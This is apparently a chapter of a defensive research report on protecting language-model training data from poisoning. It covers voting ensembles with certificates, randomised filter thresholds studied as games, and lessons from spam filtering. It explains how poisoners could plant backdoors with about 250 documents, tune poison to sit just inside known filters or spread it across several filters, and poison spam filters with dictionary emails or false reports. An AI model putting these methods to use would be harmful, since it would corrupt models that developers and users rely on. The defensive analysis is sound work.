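The certificate can never exceed *k*/2, so protection against many poisoned items requires many models, but adding models leaves less training data for each. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images could withstand while keeping their correct label. The total training time is the time per model multiplied by the number of models.

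| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate for half the images | Total training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

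Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples. On CIFAR-10, where a good network trained on all the images exceeds 90% accuracy, splitting the data into just 50 parts lowered accuracy a great deal, and the guarantee held against only nine poisoned images out of 50,000. With 250 models, the guarantee was weaker because the models disagreed so often that the winning margins shrank. Training takes fairly little compute, since each item trains only one model, but every model has to run for each query.

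Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels. For that case, Levine and Feizi let all the models learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and divided only the labels among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it could withstand 392 changed training labels.

Voting is the most popular way to obtain provable protection against poisoning, according to Rose and Oprea, and later work has tried to reduce its drawbacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by using each item to train several models according to a fixed plan. Better voting schemes may not add much more protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the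 conjecture is true, partitioned training comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

### Partitioned training for language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to language models, but only to training after pretraining. In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of choosing software tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on each part.

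They also extended the certificate, because a developer may care more about preventing one harmful answer than preventing any change. Suppose six of 11 models vote to check a bank balance, three to list payments and two to transfer money. An attacker can change the result by switching two votes from checking the balance to listing payments, which then wins five to four. Making the transfer win outright takes three changed votes.

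For half of the test requests, an attacker would need to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose another tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee applies to wrong choices too, since it only rules out changes caused by poison. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

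Longer text is harder to protect because changing one word affects all the words after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies of each of three models on human preferences between answers and had each model's copies vote on every token. With one changed training example, basic voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of a response on average, and with nine changed examples it guaranteed less than one. Guarantees against a particular harmful response extended further, to between 20 and 25 tokens with one changed example.

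Voting also helped against more poison than the certificate covers. An existing attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 parts, to make models mention a chosen subject. Voting lowered the attack's success in every comparison. In the worst case for a single model, success fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that poisoned models bring up the subject at different points in a response, so they seldom agree on the next token. An attacker who knew about the vote might be able to coordinate them better.

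All the copies started from the same pretrained model, and the guarantee covers only the examples used after pretraining. A backdoor in the shared model could therefore affect every vote. Removing that weakness would require pretraining each copy on a separate part of the data, and there appears to be no published test of this on a large language model.

A certificate against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents among 501 models would leave each with about 6.3 million, or 0.2% of the data. The total amount of training text would stay the same, but every response would require running all 501 models.

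The certificate requires so many models because it assumes that one poisoned item can control a model completely. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many changed labels each model can withstand. When the individual models were robust, splitting the training data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many. The calculation covers only changed labels and very wide networks, so it doesn't yet apply to web text.

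The same reasoning suggests that a vote among a few models could still increase the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor. If each of five language models takes about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor, a poisoner who knows the hash needs about 750 to control three of them, while one who doesn't would have to spread about 1,250 across all five. This estimate is unproven, and the developer would have to run five models for every response, each trained on a fifth of the text.

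## Choosing the filter at random

The ensembles described so far follow fixed rules, so a poisoner who knows the filters can predict whether a page will pass. A developer can remove that certainty by choosing the filter at random. Even a poisoner who knows every filter and its probability then won't know which one will be applied to a given page. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

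### Poison just inside the line

Security systems usually run at a single threshold, which their owners choose to limit the harm from errors. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) point out that this is the best choice only if attackers don't react, because an attacker who knows the threshold can attack just below it.

In *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier whose accuracy was 96.8% without poison and 95.5% with a poisoning rate of 40% and no filter. When they added a fixed filter and placed the poison just inside its threshold, accuracy fell to 94.9%, lower than with no filter, because the filter removed genuine items and missed the poison. However, the data set had only 600 items, so the 0.6-point gap could be due to chance.

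Suppose a developer picks the threshold for a suspicion score uniformly at random between 0.3 and 0.7. A page that scores 0.49 passes about half the time, and one that scores 0.69 almost never does. If more suspicious pages do more harm, the poisoner has to weigh that harm against the chance that the page passes.

### The filtering game

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this trade-off into a game. The developer picks a radius θ and removes every item farther than θ from the centre of the data. At the same time, the poisoner picks a distance *r* for each poisoned item. The poisoner's payoff is

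total of *E*(*r*) over all poisoned items with *r* ≤ θ, plus Γ(θ)

Here *E*(*r*) is the harm that one item does at distance *r*, and it grows with *r*. Γ(θ) is the harm from losing genuine data, and it grows as the filter gets stricter. The developer loses exactly what the poisoner gains, so this is a zero-sum game. Ou and Samavi assume that poison hardly moves the centre, which is reasonable if the developer uses a robust estimate of the centre, such as a median, and there isn't much poison.

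If the poisoner knows θ, the best response is to put all the poison exactly at that distance, unless the filter is so strict that poison inside it does no harm. If the developer knows where the poison is, the best response is to set the radius just inside it. Once the poison is so close to the centre that removing it would do more harm than good, the developer does better to drop the filter. The poisoner then moves the poison back out, and the cycle repeats.

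A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Ou and Samavi write in their abstract that they prove no such equilibrium exists in fixed strategies, but in their formal proposition they claim only that one is "very unlikely" to exist. Their proof allows for an equilibrium if the distance at which poison starts to do harm happens to equal the distance at which stricter filtering stops being worthwhile.

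The result also depends on the poisoner being free to make fine adjustments to the poison. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) analyses a simpler game in which vehicles train a shared model, and the only choices are whether the attacker attacks and whether the defender switches on a defence. That game has fixed equilibria. For example, both sides act if attacking still leaves the attacker better off despite the defence, and defending leaves the defender better off when attacked.

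Ou and Samavi's game always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In it, the developer uses at least two radii, and the following product is the same for every radius *r* in use:

*E*(*r*) × (probability that the filter's radius is at least *r*)

The second factor is the chance that an item at distance *r* passes. If the product were lower at one radius than at another, the poisoner would put nothing at the first radius. The developer could then loosen the filter there slightly and keep more genuine data without attracting any poison, so the original mixture can't have been the best one.

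### A worked mixture

Suppose there are two filters, one strict and one loose. A poisoned item does harm of 1 if the poisoner designs it to pass the strict filter, and 3 if it can pass only the loose one. The loss from discarding genuine data is 2 with the strict filter and 0.5 with the loose one.

With fixed choices, one side always has a reason to switch. Against a strict filter, the poisoner uses the less harmful item, and the developer's total loss is 2 + 1 = 3. The developer could cut that to 1.5 by switching to the loose filter. The poisoner would then switch to the more harmful item, which would raise the loss to 3.5, and the developer would return to the strict filter.

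The table shows what happens if the developer chooses at random and the poisoner knows the probabilities.

| Probability of the loose filter | Average harm, safe item | Average harm, risky item | Average cost in genuine data | Total if the poisoner picks the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

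The best mixture uses the loose filter one time in three. Both items then do the same average harm (3 × 1/3 = 1 × 1), so the poisoner gains nothing by preferring either. If the loose filter were used more often, the risky item would do more harm on average than the other.

The poison does as much average harm under this mixture as it does when the developer always filters strictly. The whole improvement of 0.5 comes from the genuine data the developer keeps when using the loose filter. Randomness lets a developer filter strictly only some of the time without giving the poisoner any advantage. But if the harm from discarding genuine data under the strict filter exceeded 3.5 in this example, always using the loose filter would be best.

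### The test on spam

Ou and Samavi tested their method on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. They trained a linear classifier on 70% of the emails and assumed the attacker could manipulate 20% of the training data. An algorithm chose the filters and their probabilities.

| Number of filters | Share of data each filter removes | Probability of each | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
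| 3 | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

Both mixtures beat every fixed filter that they tried. Adding a fourth and a fifth filter made little difference.

This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one small data set and one linear model. The results for two and three filters differ by only about seven of the 1,381 test emails, which could be chance. The algorithm also needs an estimate of how much harm poison does at each distance, which Ou and Samavi got from their runs with fixed filters.

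Those estimates look rough. If the equal-product condition holds for the two-filter mixture, an item at the edge of the 15.7% filter does about 51% as much harm as one at the edge of the 5.8% filter. In the three-filter mixture, an item at the edge of the 16.3% filter does 33% as much. For both figures to be right, harm would have to fall by a third while the filter removed 0.6% more of the data.

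### Announcing the odds

The zero-sum assumption is also questionable. A company that wants a model to praise its products has no interest in making the developer throw away good data, but a zero-sum model counts that loss as the poisoner's gain. Dritsoula (2017) argues that zero-sum models of poisoning are too pessimistic and lead defenders to choose worse defences than they could.

Lisý and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their game, stronger attacks earn the attacker a larger reward, but detection brings a penalty, and the defender has separate losses for false alarms and missed attacks. They calculated the best strategies from the measured error rates of real network intrusion detectors. In one case, an attacker guessing passwords chooses how many to try per second. The defender's best strategy used the threshold with the lowest everyday losses 54% of the time and stricter ones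 often enough that the attacker did best by guessing at less than half the rate.

They repeated the calculation for 34 other detectors and compared random thresholds with the best fixed one. Randomising cut the defender's expected loss by 15% on average if the defender announced the probabilities in advance, and by 9% if both sides chose at the same time. Announcing helps because an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses the weakest attack worth making. When both sides choose at the same time, the attacker also has to randomise, and some of the resulting attacks are strong. Randomising therefore fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, since the defender only has to keep the outcome of the draw secret.

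The savings might be smaller for training data. They come from a calculation with assumed costs, and part of the deterrent is the penalty for being caught, such as having an address blocked. A web poisoner whose page fails a filter loses only the effort of writing it. When Lisý and colleagues raised the penalty enough in a version with two thresholds, the attacker's best choice was not to attack.

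### Filters that want different things

A page that passes a filter's strictest threshold also passes all the looser ones, so the poisoner always has a safe option. Choosing at random between filters with conflicting criteria can remove that option. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that shortening a tarpit's paragraphs almost eliminated its pages from FineWeb but let a few more through DCLM.

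*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves when such a mixture helps. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is just a random rule with all the probability on one option. It is strictly better when the best fixed rule makes some mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that people can't game in the same way. Someone who can game only one of them then has to guess which one will apply, or give up.

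How much this is worth depends on how often the filters disagree. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a defender who chooses between two classifiers afresh for every item. They first showed that an attacker can copy any single classifier that the defender was able to learn efficiently, given enough examples of its decisions. Random choice makes the copy imperfect. If the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of items and the defender uses one of them with probability *p*, the best copy is wrong at a rate of

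Δ × (the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*)

They then considered an attacker who designs an item to fool one of the two classifiers. The item always fools that classifier and fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be used, so the defender does best to use each half the time, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of items, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time.

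Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, because at least one is wrong whenever they do. If each is wrong 5% of the time, their disagreement rate Δ is at most 10%. Choosing at random between accurate filters therefore helps little, and the filters it would help most are too inaccurate to use. Vorobeychik and Li found this pattern in spam classifiers trained on separate halves of the features of the Enron emails. Random choice made the pair harder to copy, but this advantage shrank as the classifiers were trained on more data.

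Their advice changes for indiscriminate attacks, which don't depend much on which classifier the defender uses. Against these, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. By this reasoning, a developer has little reason to randomise against Poison Fountain's untuned output, but more reason to do so against someone who carefully fits backdoor documents to a known filter. Even then, the poisoner may find a document that passes both filters, in which case choosing between them at random doesn't help.

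According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), choosing among classifiers at random is never more vulnerable than using the weakest one, but averaging their scores can be.

### One draw per document or one per corpus

A developer can draw a filter at random for each document, or draw one filter and apply it to the whole corpus. Ou and Samavi model one draw per game, while Vorobeychik and Li, and Geary and Gouk, model one draw per item. If each item adds to the total harm separately, the average harm is the same either way. The harm from a backdoor doesn't add up this way, because a backdoor needs a certain number of documents and gains little from more.

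Suppose a backdoor needs 250 documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and each document has a 50% chance of passing.

| Documents placed | Chance that at least 250 pass, one draw per document | Chance that at least 250 pass, one draw for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Almost 0 | 50% |
| 500 | 52% | 50% |
| 540 | 96% | 50% |
| 600 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

If the developer draws a filter separately for each document, and has a one-half chance of removing each poisoned one, the poisoner only has to place a little more than twice as many. Over hundreds of documents, about half the poison is removed, so the effect is the same as a fixed filter that catches half of it. If the developer instead draws one filter for the whole corpus, the attack succeeds or fails as a whole, and adding documents of the same kind doesn't improve its odds. A developer worried about backdoors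 should therefore prefer a single draw.

At least one well-known language model did learn from randomly filtered data, though not for security. The developers of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, describe their method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They scored each web page for quality from 0 to 1, drew a random number for it and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. They wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that didn't resemble their examples of good text. From the distribution they used, the chance of keeping a page is

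(2 − score)⁻⁹

A page that scores 1 always passes. The chance of passing is about 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. To get 250 pages through, a poisoner would need about 590 pages that score 0.9, or 9,600 that score 0.5. The random filter therefore gives poisoners the same incentive as a fixed threshold, to write pages that the classifier scores highly. It also gives crude poison a small chance of passing, whereas a fixed threshold would block it.

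*The Pile* (2021), a public collection of training text, used the same method with an exponent of −3 instead of GPT-3's −9. This kept 23.9% of its web pages, compared with 6.0% at −9. At −3, a page that scores 0.5 has a 30% chance of being kept. By contrast, the rules described in *Olmo 3* have fixed cut-offs. For example, they remove any page with fewer than five sentences.

No published study appears to have tested random filtering as a defence against poison in language-model data. The arithmetic above shows how many documents would pass, but the game also requires an estimate of how much harm each kind of poison does. Nobody has measured this harm for a range of filters on web text, and measuring it would require training many models.

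### Repeated runs and spread bets

Poison that stays on the web can get through each time a developer collects new data and filters it. If each random draw of a filter lets the poison through with probability 1/3, the chance that it gets into at least one of *n* training sets is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 70% for three sets and 87% for five. The same calculation applies if the poisoner is targeting any one of five developers. Each model is still as well protected as before, so how much this matters depends on whether one poisoned model is enough for the attacker.

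If a developer keeps the first draw for all later runs, the filter becomes a fixed secret that poisoners can gradually learn. The timing of the draw matters too. In one model in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the decision-maker reveals the chosen rule before people respond, so they can adapt to the actual rule instead of the probabilities. A developer can avoid this by drawing the filter after the web crawl has finished. Publishing the draw afterwards does no harm if the next run uses a new one.

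Fu and colleagues studied a data collector that adapts its threshold to earlier attacks instead of choosing it at random. The collector gathers data in rounds, and the attacker knows the threshold from the previous round. The collector either adjusts the next threshold according to where the last poison appeared or switches permanently to a stricter one if too much poison arrives. In the test with 600 items, these methods gave 95.6% to 96.1% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for a fixed threshold the attacker knew. But the collector has to recognise from each round's data how badly it was poisoned, which developers of language models can seldom do.

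Poisoners can also target every filter within a single run. Suppose the developer draws one of two filters for the whole corpus, and no document can pass both. A poisoner who writes 250 documents for each filter will get 250 through whichever one is drawn. The attack takes 500 documents, about as many as when the developer draws a filter separately for each document. With ten incompatible filters it would take 2,500, which is still not many for an automated spammer.

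Dividing poison among the possible filters works less well for attacks that depend on the share of poison in the data. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, but can supply only a fixed amount of text, gets half as much through by tailoring half of it to each of two filters. Random choice may therefore protect better against general damage than against backdoors.

A developer could also draw one filter at random for each website or supplier. A poisoner with one site would then face a single draw, as when one filter is drawn for the whole corpus, but a poisoner who posts comments on hundreds of sites would face hundreds of draws, so the share of their poison that gets through would again be close to the average.

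### Objections to random defences

Several studies have reported that randomness makes classifiers harder to fool. For example, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) found that adding randomness to both the training and the use of a random forest, a common kind of classifier, made it more robust on spam and network intrusion data.

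*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers should avoid randomness where they can. The first reason it gives is that an attacker can try again. If a random defence judges an input correctly with probability *p* each time, it judges the same input correctly *N* times in a row with probability *pᴺ*. With *p* at 0.9, an attacker who submits the same input 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed defence gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting a failed input doesn't help.

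This objection applies directly to filters that make a new draw for every document. Removing duplicates helps a little. A developer could also compute each draw from the document's text and a secret number, so that exact copies get the same result, but a reworded copy would still get a new draw. If the filter instead makes one draw for the whole corpus, the attacker gets only one attempt per training run.

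Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness adds little. They took three published defences that add random noise to images and made each one use the same noise every time. Two of them resisted attacks almost as well as before, although one had to combine about five noisy copies of each image. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses another model to clean it up. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% when it alternated between two patterns and 88% with three. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning. But a 21-point drop is not negligible, and a little variation evidently helped.

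These experiments don't refute the case for random thresholds. Their noise varies how a single classifier processes an image, whereas Ou and Samavi's developer chooses between filters that lead poisoners to use different kinds of poison. In the worked example, the developer loses at least 3 with any fixed choice that the poisoner knows, and 2.5 with the random choice.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to remove randomness, which is to draw several versions of a random classifier in advance and always use their majority vote. This makes decisions consistent, and for many classifiers it preserves most of the robustness. For thresholds, the protection would be lost, because the majority vote always matches the middle threshold, which a poisoner can aim for like any other. In the worked example, the strict filter is drawn two times in three, so with enough draws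 the majority would almost certainly be strict, and the total would go back up to 3.

The second reason Lucas and colleagues give, which is harder to answer, is that randomness makes a defence difficult to evaluate. An attack that improves its input step by step gets a noisy signal and may fail even if the defence is weak, and designers may mistake this failure for real protection. Lucas and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a random defence to test a fixed version as well. This is fairly easy when the random choice is among a few filters. The developer can design poison for each filter, run it through all of them without randomness, and weight the results by each filter's probability of being chosen.

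## What spam filtering showed

Spammers and email providers have been adapting to each other for more than two decades. A spammer trying to get an email into an inbox faces much the same task as a poisoner trying to get a page into a training set. Many spam filters also learn from the mail they receive, so a spammer can poison the filter itself.

### Rules that anyone could test

Until 2002 nearly all spam filters relied on hand-written rules, according to Graham (2003), a programmer who helped popularise the statistical filters that followed. The rules looked for certain phrases, too many capitals, or errors in the headers, the technical lines that record an email's sender and route. Graham estimated that SpamAssassin, a free filter with public rules, could catch 90% to 95% of spam. But spammers could run the same rules on their own computers before sending anything. Some websites offered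 this test for free, and a company called Assurance Systems told senders whether SpamAssassin would block their mail. These services show that senders wanted to test against public rules, though Graham gives no figures for how much it helped them.

Other filters compared each email with known spam, much as deduplication compares web pages. Spammers responded by adding random characters to every copy. Graham estimated that these filters caught only 50% to 70% of spam.

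Statistical filters learn from examples. The most common kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, then adds up the evidence from all the words in a new message. Spammers can't look up the weight a filter gives each word, but they can guess or measure it.

### A game between spammer and filter

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the spammer and the filter as two players who respond to each other. Each change to an email lowers the spammer's utility, and getting the email through raises it. Suppose an email scores 4 points above the filter's threshold, and the spammer knows four innocent words that would lower the score by 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. The first three lower it by only 3.7, so the spammer needs all four, which lower it by 4.3. If each added word lowers the spammer's utility by 1, the spammer adds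 all four whenever getting through is worth more than 4.

A filter that expects this can do the same calculation backwards. For each email *x*′ that arrives, it works out which original spam emails a spammer would have turned into *x*′:

probability that a spam email arrives as *x*′ = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′

An email that scores just below the old threshold and contains the four innocent words most useful to spammers now looks suspicious, because many different spam emails would end up in that form.

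Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms. In the version below, blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

| Filter | What the spammer did | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
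| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adapted | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Used synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adapted | Used synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Added words let all the spam past the ordinary filter. The adapted filter did as well as if nobody had attacked, and even blocked fewer legitimate messages. It was built on the assumption that spammers would always disguise obvious spam, so it treated a message that looked like undisguised spam as probably genuine. A careless spammer who disguised nothing could therefore get through.

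The filter has other advantages in the model too. It is given the spammer's costs and trained on clean data, and the spammer doesn't expect it to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues ran many rounds in which the spammer added words, the two sides never reached a stable state. The spammer added innocent words, and the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the spammer used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, in a cycle like the one Ou and Samavi later described for filters with a fixed radius.

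### Innocent words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek counted how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They attacked naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on Hotmail messages.

Adding random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, similarly found that only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. Common English words worked better, but the spammer typically needed about a thousand of them. The best method without feedback was to choose words that occur much more often in public texts, such as news articles, than in a public archive of spam.

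A spammer who could send test messages did even better. Lowd and Meek's method changes a legitimate message into spam one word at a time, stopping as soon as the filter blocks it. Any word that gets this message through when added is a good word. To find the best good words, the spammer adds suspicious words to the message and checks which good words still get it through.

| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
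|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Took the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Looked for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Query access cut the number of words a spammer had to add by about three quarters for one filter and by 94% for the other. But hiding the filter didn't stop the attack, since a spammer without feedback could still succeed by adding a paragraph or two.

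The figures without feedback somewhat overstate how well a spammer would do, because they come from whichever of four text collections worked best, and a spammer who knew nothing about the filter wouldn't know which one to use. With words from news articles, it took 112 additions to get past naive Bayes but 735 to get past maximum entropy.

Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer with query access could get spam past it by adding far fewer words. The maximum entropy filter gave some words very large weights, so a few of them could outweigh everything else in an email. When Lowd and Meek forced its weights to be smaller, attacks took 60% to 100% more words. A developer who chooses a filter only for its accuracy on ordinary data may choose one that is easier to attack.

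Testing is more worthwhile against a larger target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The spammer also needs a way to see the results. Graham-Cumming once found a small set of effective words by sending 10,000 emails to one user, each with a remote image that revealed whether the email had arrived. Email programs that don't load remote images prevent this kind of feedback.

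### Retraining on what got through

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, adding good words to spam reduced the amount that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. They then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, including disguised spam with correct labels, and repeated these messages to give them more weight. After retraining, the amount of disguised spam the filters blocked was between 0.15% lower and 1.4% higher than the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack.

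Lowd and Meek describe this test as preliminary. The spammer kept using the same word lists, and the result will hold in practice only if filters can learn faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also requires someone to label the spam that got through. Email users can report it, but developers of language models rarely learn which of the pages they kept were poison.

### Poisoning the filter itself

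A spam filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from mail that spammers write to mislead it. Graham-Cumming noticed that in the early 2000s, firms selling other kinds of filter said statistical filters were easy to poison, while Graham and a firm that sold a statistical filter said they weren't.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a free statistical filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate email that the user turns it off, and so sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because SpamBayes learns to treat all the words in these emails as signs of spam when the user correctly marks them as spam.

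SpamBayes first scores each word by comparing how often it appears in the two kinds of email:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate email containing it)

Suppose a user has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and "lunch" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. Its spam score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate email. After 101 dictionary emails are added to the spam, "lunch" appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, or about 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.68. The score of a word that appears in 40% of legitimate emails and 10% of spam barely changes, from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of less common words, which often provide the best evidence that an email is legitimate.

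Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. When the attack emails contained a list of 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate emails. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% is a share of emails, and the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the emails, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% they made up about three quarters of the training text. A filter could ignore very long emails, or learn from only part of each one, but the attacker could then spread the dictionary over more emails.

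A more selective attack aims at one future email. For example, a company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam that contains a rival's name, products and staff, so that the customer's filter blocks the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues simulated this kind of attack with 300 attack emails and a SpamBayes filter trained on 5,000 others. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

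Graham-Cumming tried to weaken a spam filter that automatically learned from its own decisions. The attack filled the filter's memory with thousands of meaningless words, which lowered the spam probability of every real word. It used 341,700 one-word emails to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, and would have failed against a filter that removed rare words from its memory.

These experiments show that poisoning can work, but not that spammers were doing it. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared the dictionary attack to one in a 2004 report Mason had co-written. Mason had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since.

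### Testing each email before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. To check an email, the developer trains one small filter with it and another without it, then compares their mistakes on emails whose labels are known. If adding the email causes too many extra mistakes, the developer leaves it out of the training data.

In their first test, they trained each filter on 20 messages, checked it on 50, and repeated this five times with different samples. Every dictionary email made the filter lose at least 6.8 legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam made it lose at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the dictionary emails and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

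The defence has drawbacks. In a later test with larger samples, it wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, and the share of legitimate email the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some of the rejected emails had been making it less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long. The defence might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from.

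The defense failed against the attack on a single future email because that email wasn't among the ones used for checking. A backdoor in a language model would go undetected for the same reason unless the developer happened to test its trigger. Any one of 250 poisoned documents would also have very little effect alone. And a developer with billions of documents couldn't train even a small model with and without each one.

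Nelson and colleagues also tried moving SpamBayes's thresholds to match the poisoned scores. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate emails as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam "unsure", so the user had to sort it.

### False reports to Gmail

Large email providers train their spam filters partly on users' reports of which messages are spam and which aren't. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts to mistrain Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". This is better evidence of real poisoning than the SpamBayes experiments, because Google observed it in a working system. But Bursztein doesn't report how many false reports there were, or how much spam got through as a result.

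Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any user or small group can supply, and giving less weight to each additional report from the same source. Before deploying a new filter, the developer can run it beside the old one on the same mail and investigate large differences. The developer can also require it to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages correctly. These checks take much less work than testing every email because they are done once per update. They would probably miss a change that affects only a few unusual messages.

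Attackers can also make false complaints about competitors. Bursztein therefore advises against punishing anyone on the strength of user reports alone.

Retraining lets a filter recover from new tricks, but each retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison it. The same problem has returned with AI systems. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can poison classifiers through the updates that developers base on new attacks.

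### Private filters and personal filters

Google doesn't publish Gmail's filter, but spammers have still found weaknesses in it. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer hid a list of reputable web domains in an earlier copy, where the filter would read it but the recipient wouldn't. This good-word attack on a private filter didn't require the filter's code, because anyone with a Gmail account could see how Gmail displayed attachments.

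Secrecy still makes it harder for spammers to test Gmail's filter, because they have to send real emails, which Google can see and limit. Bursztein advises developers to give anyone testing a filter as little information as possible, and to delay whatever they do give.

In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) proposed giving each user a different filter, trained on that person's own mail. A spammer could no longer adjust a message until it passed one copy of the filter and then send it to everyone. The words that marked a message as innocent would also vary, since they would include the names of each user's friends and their work terms.

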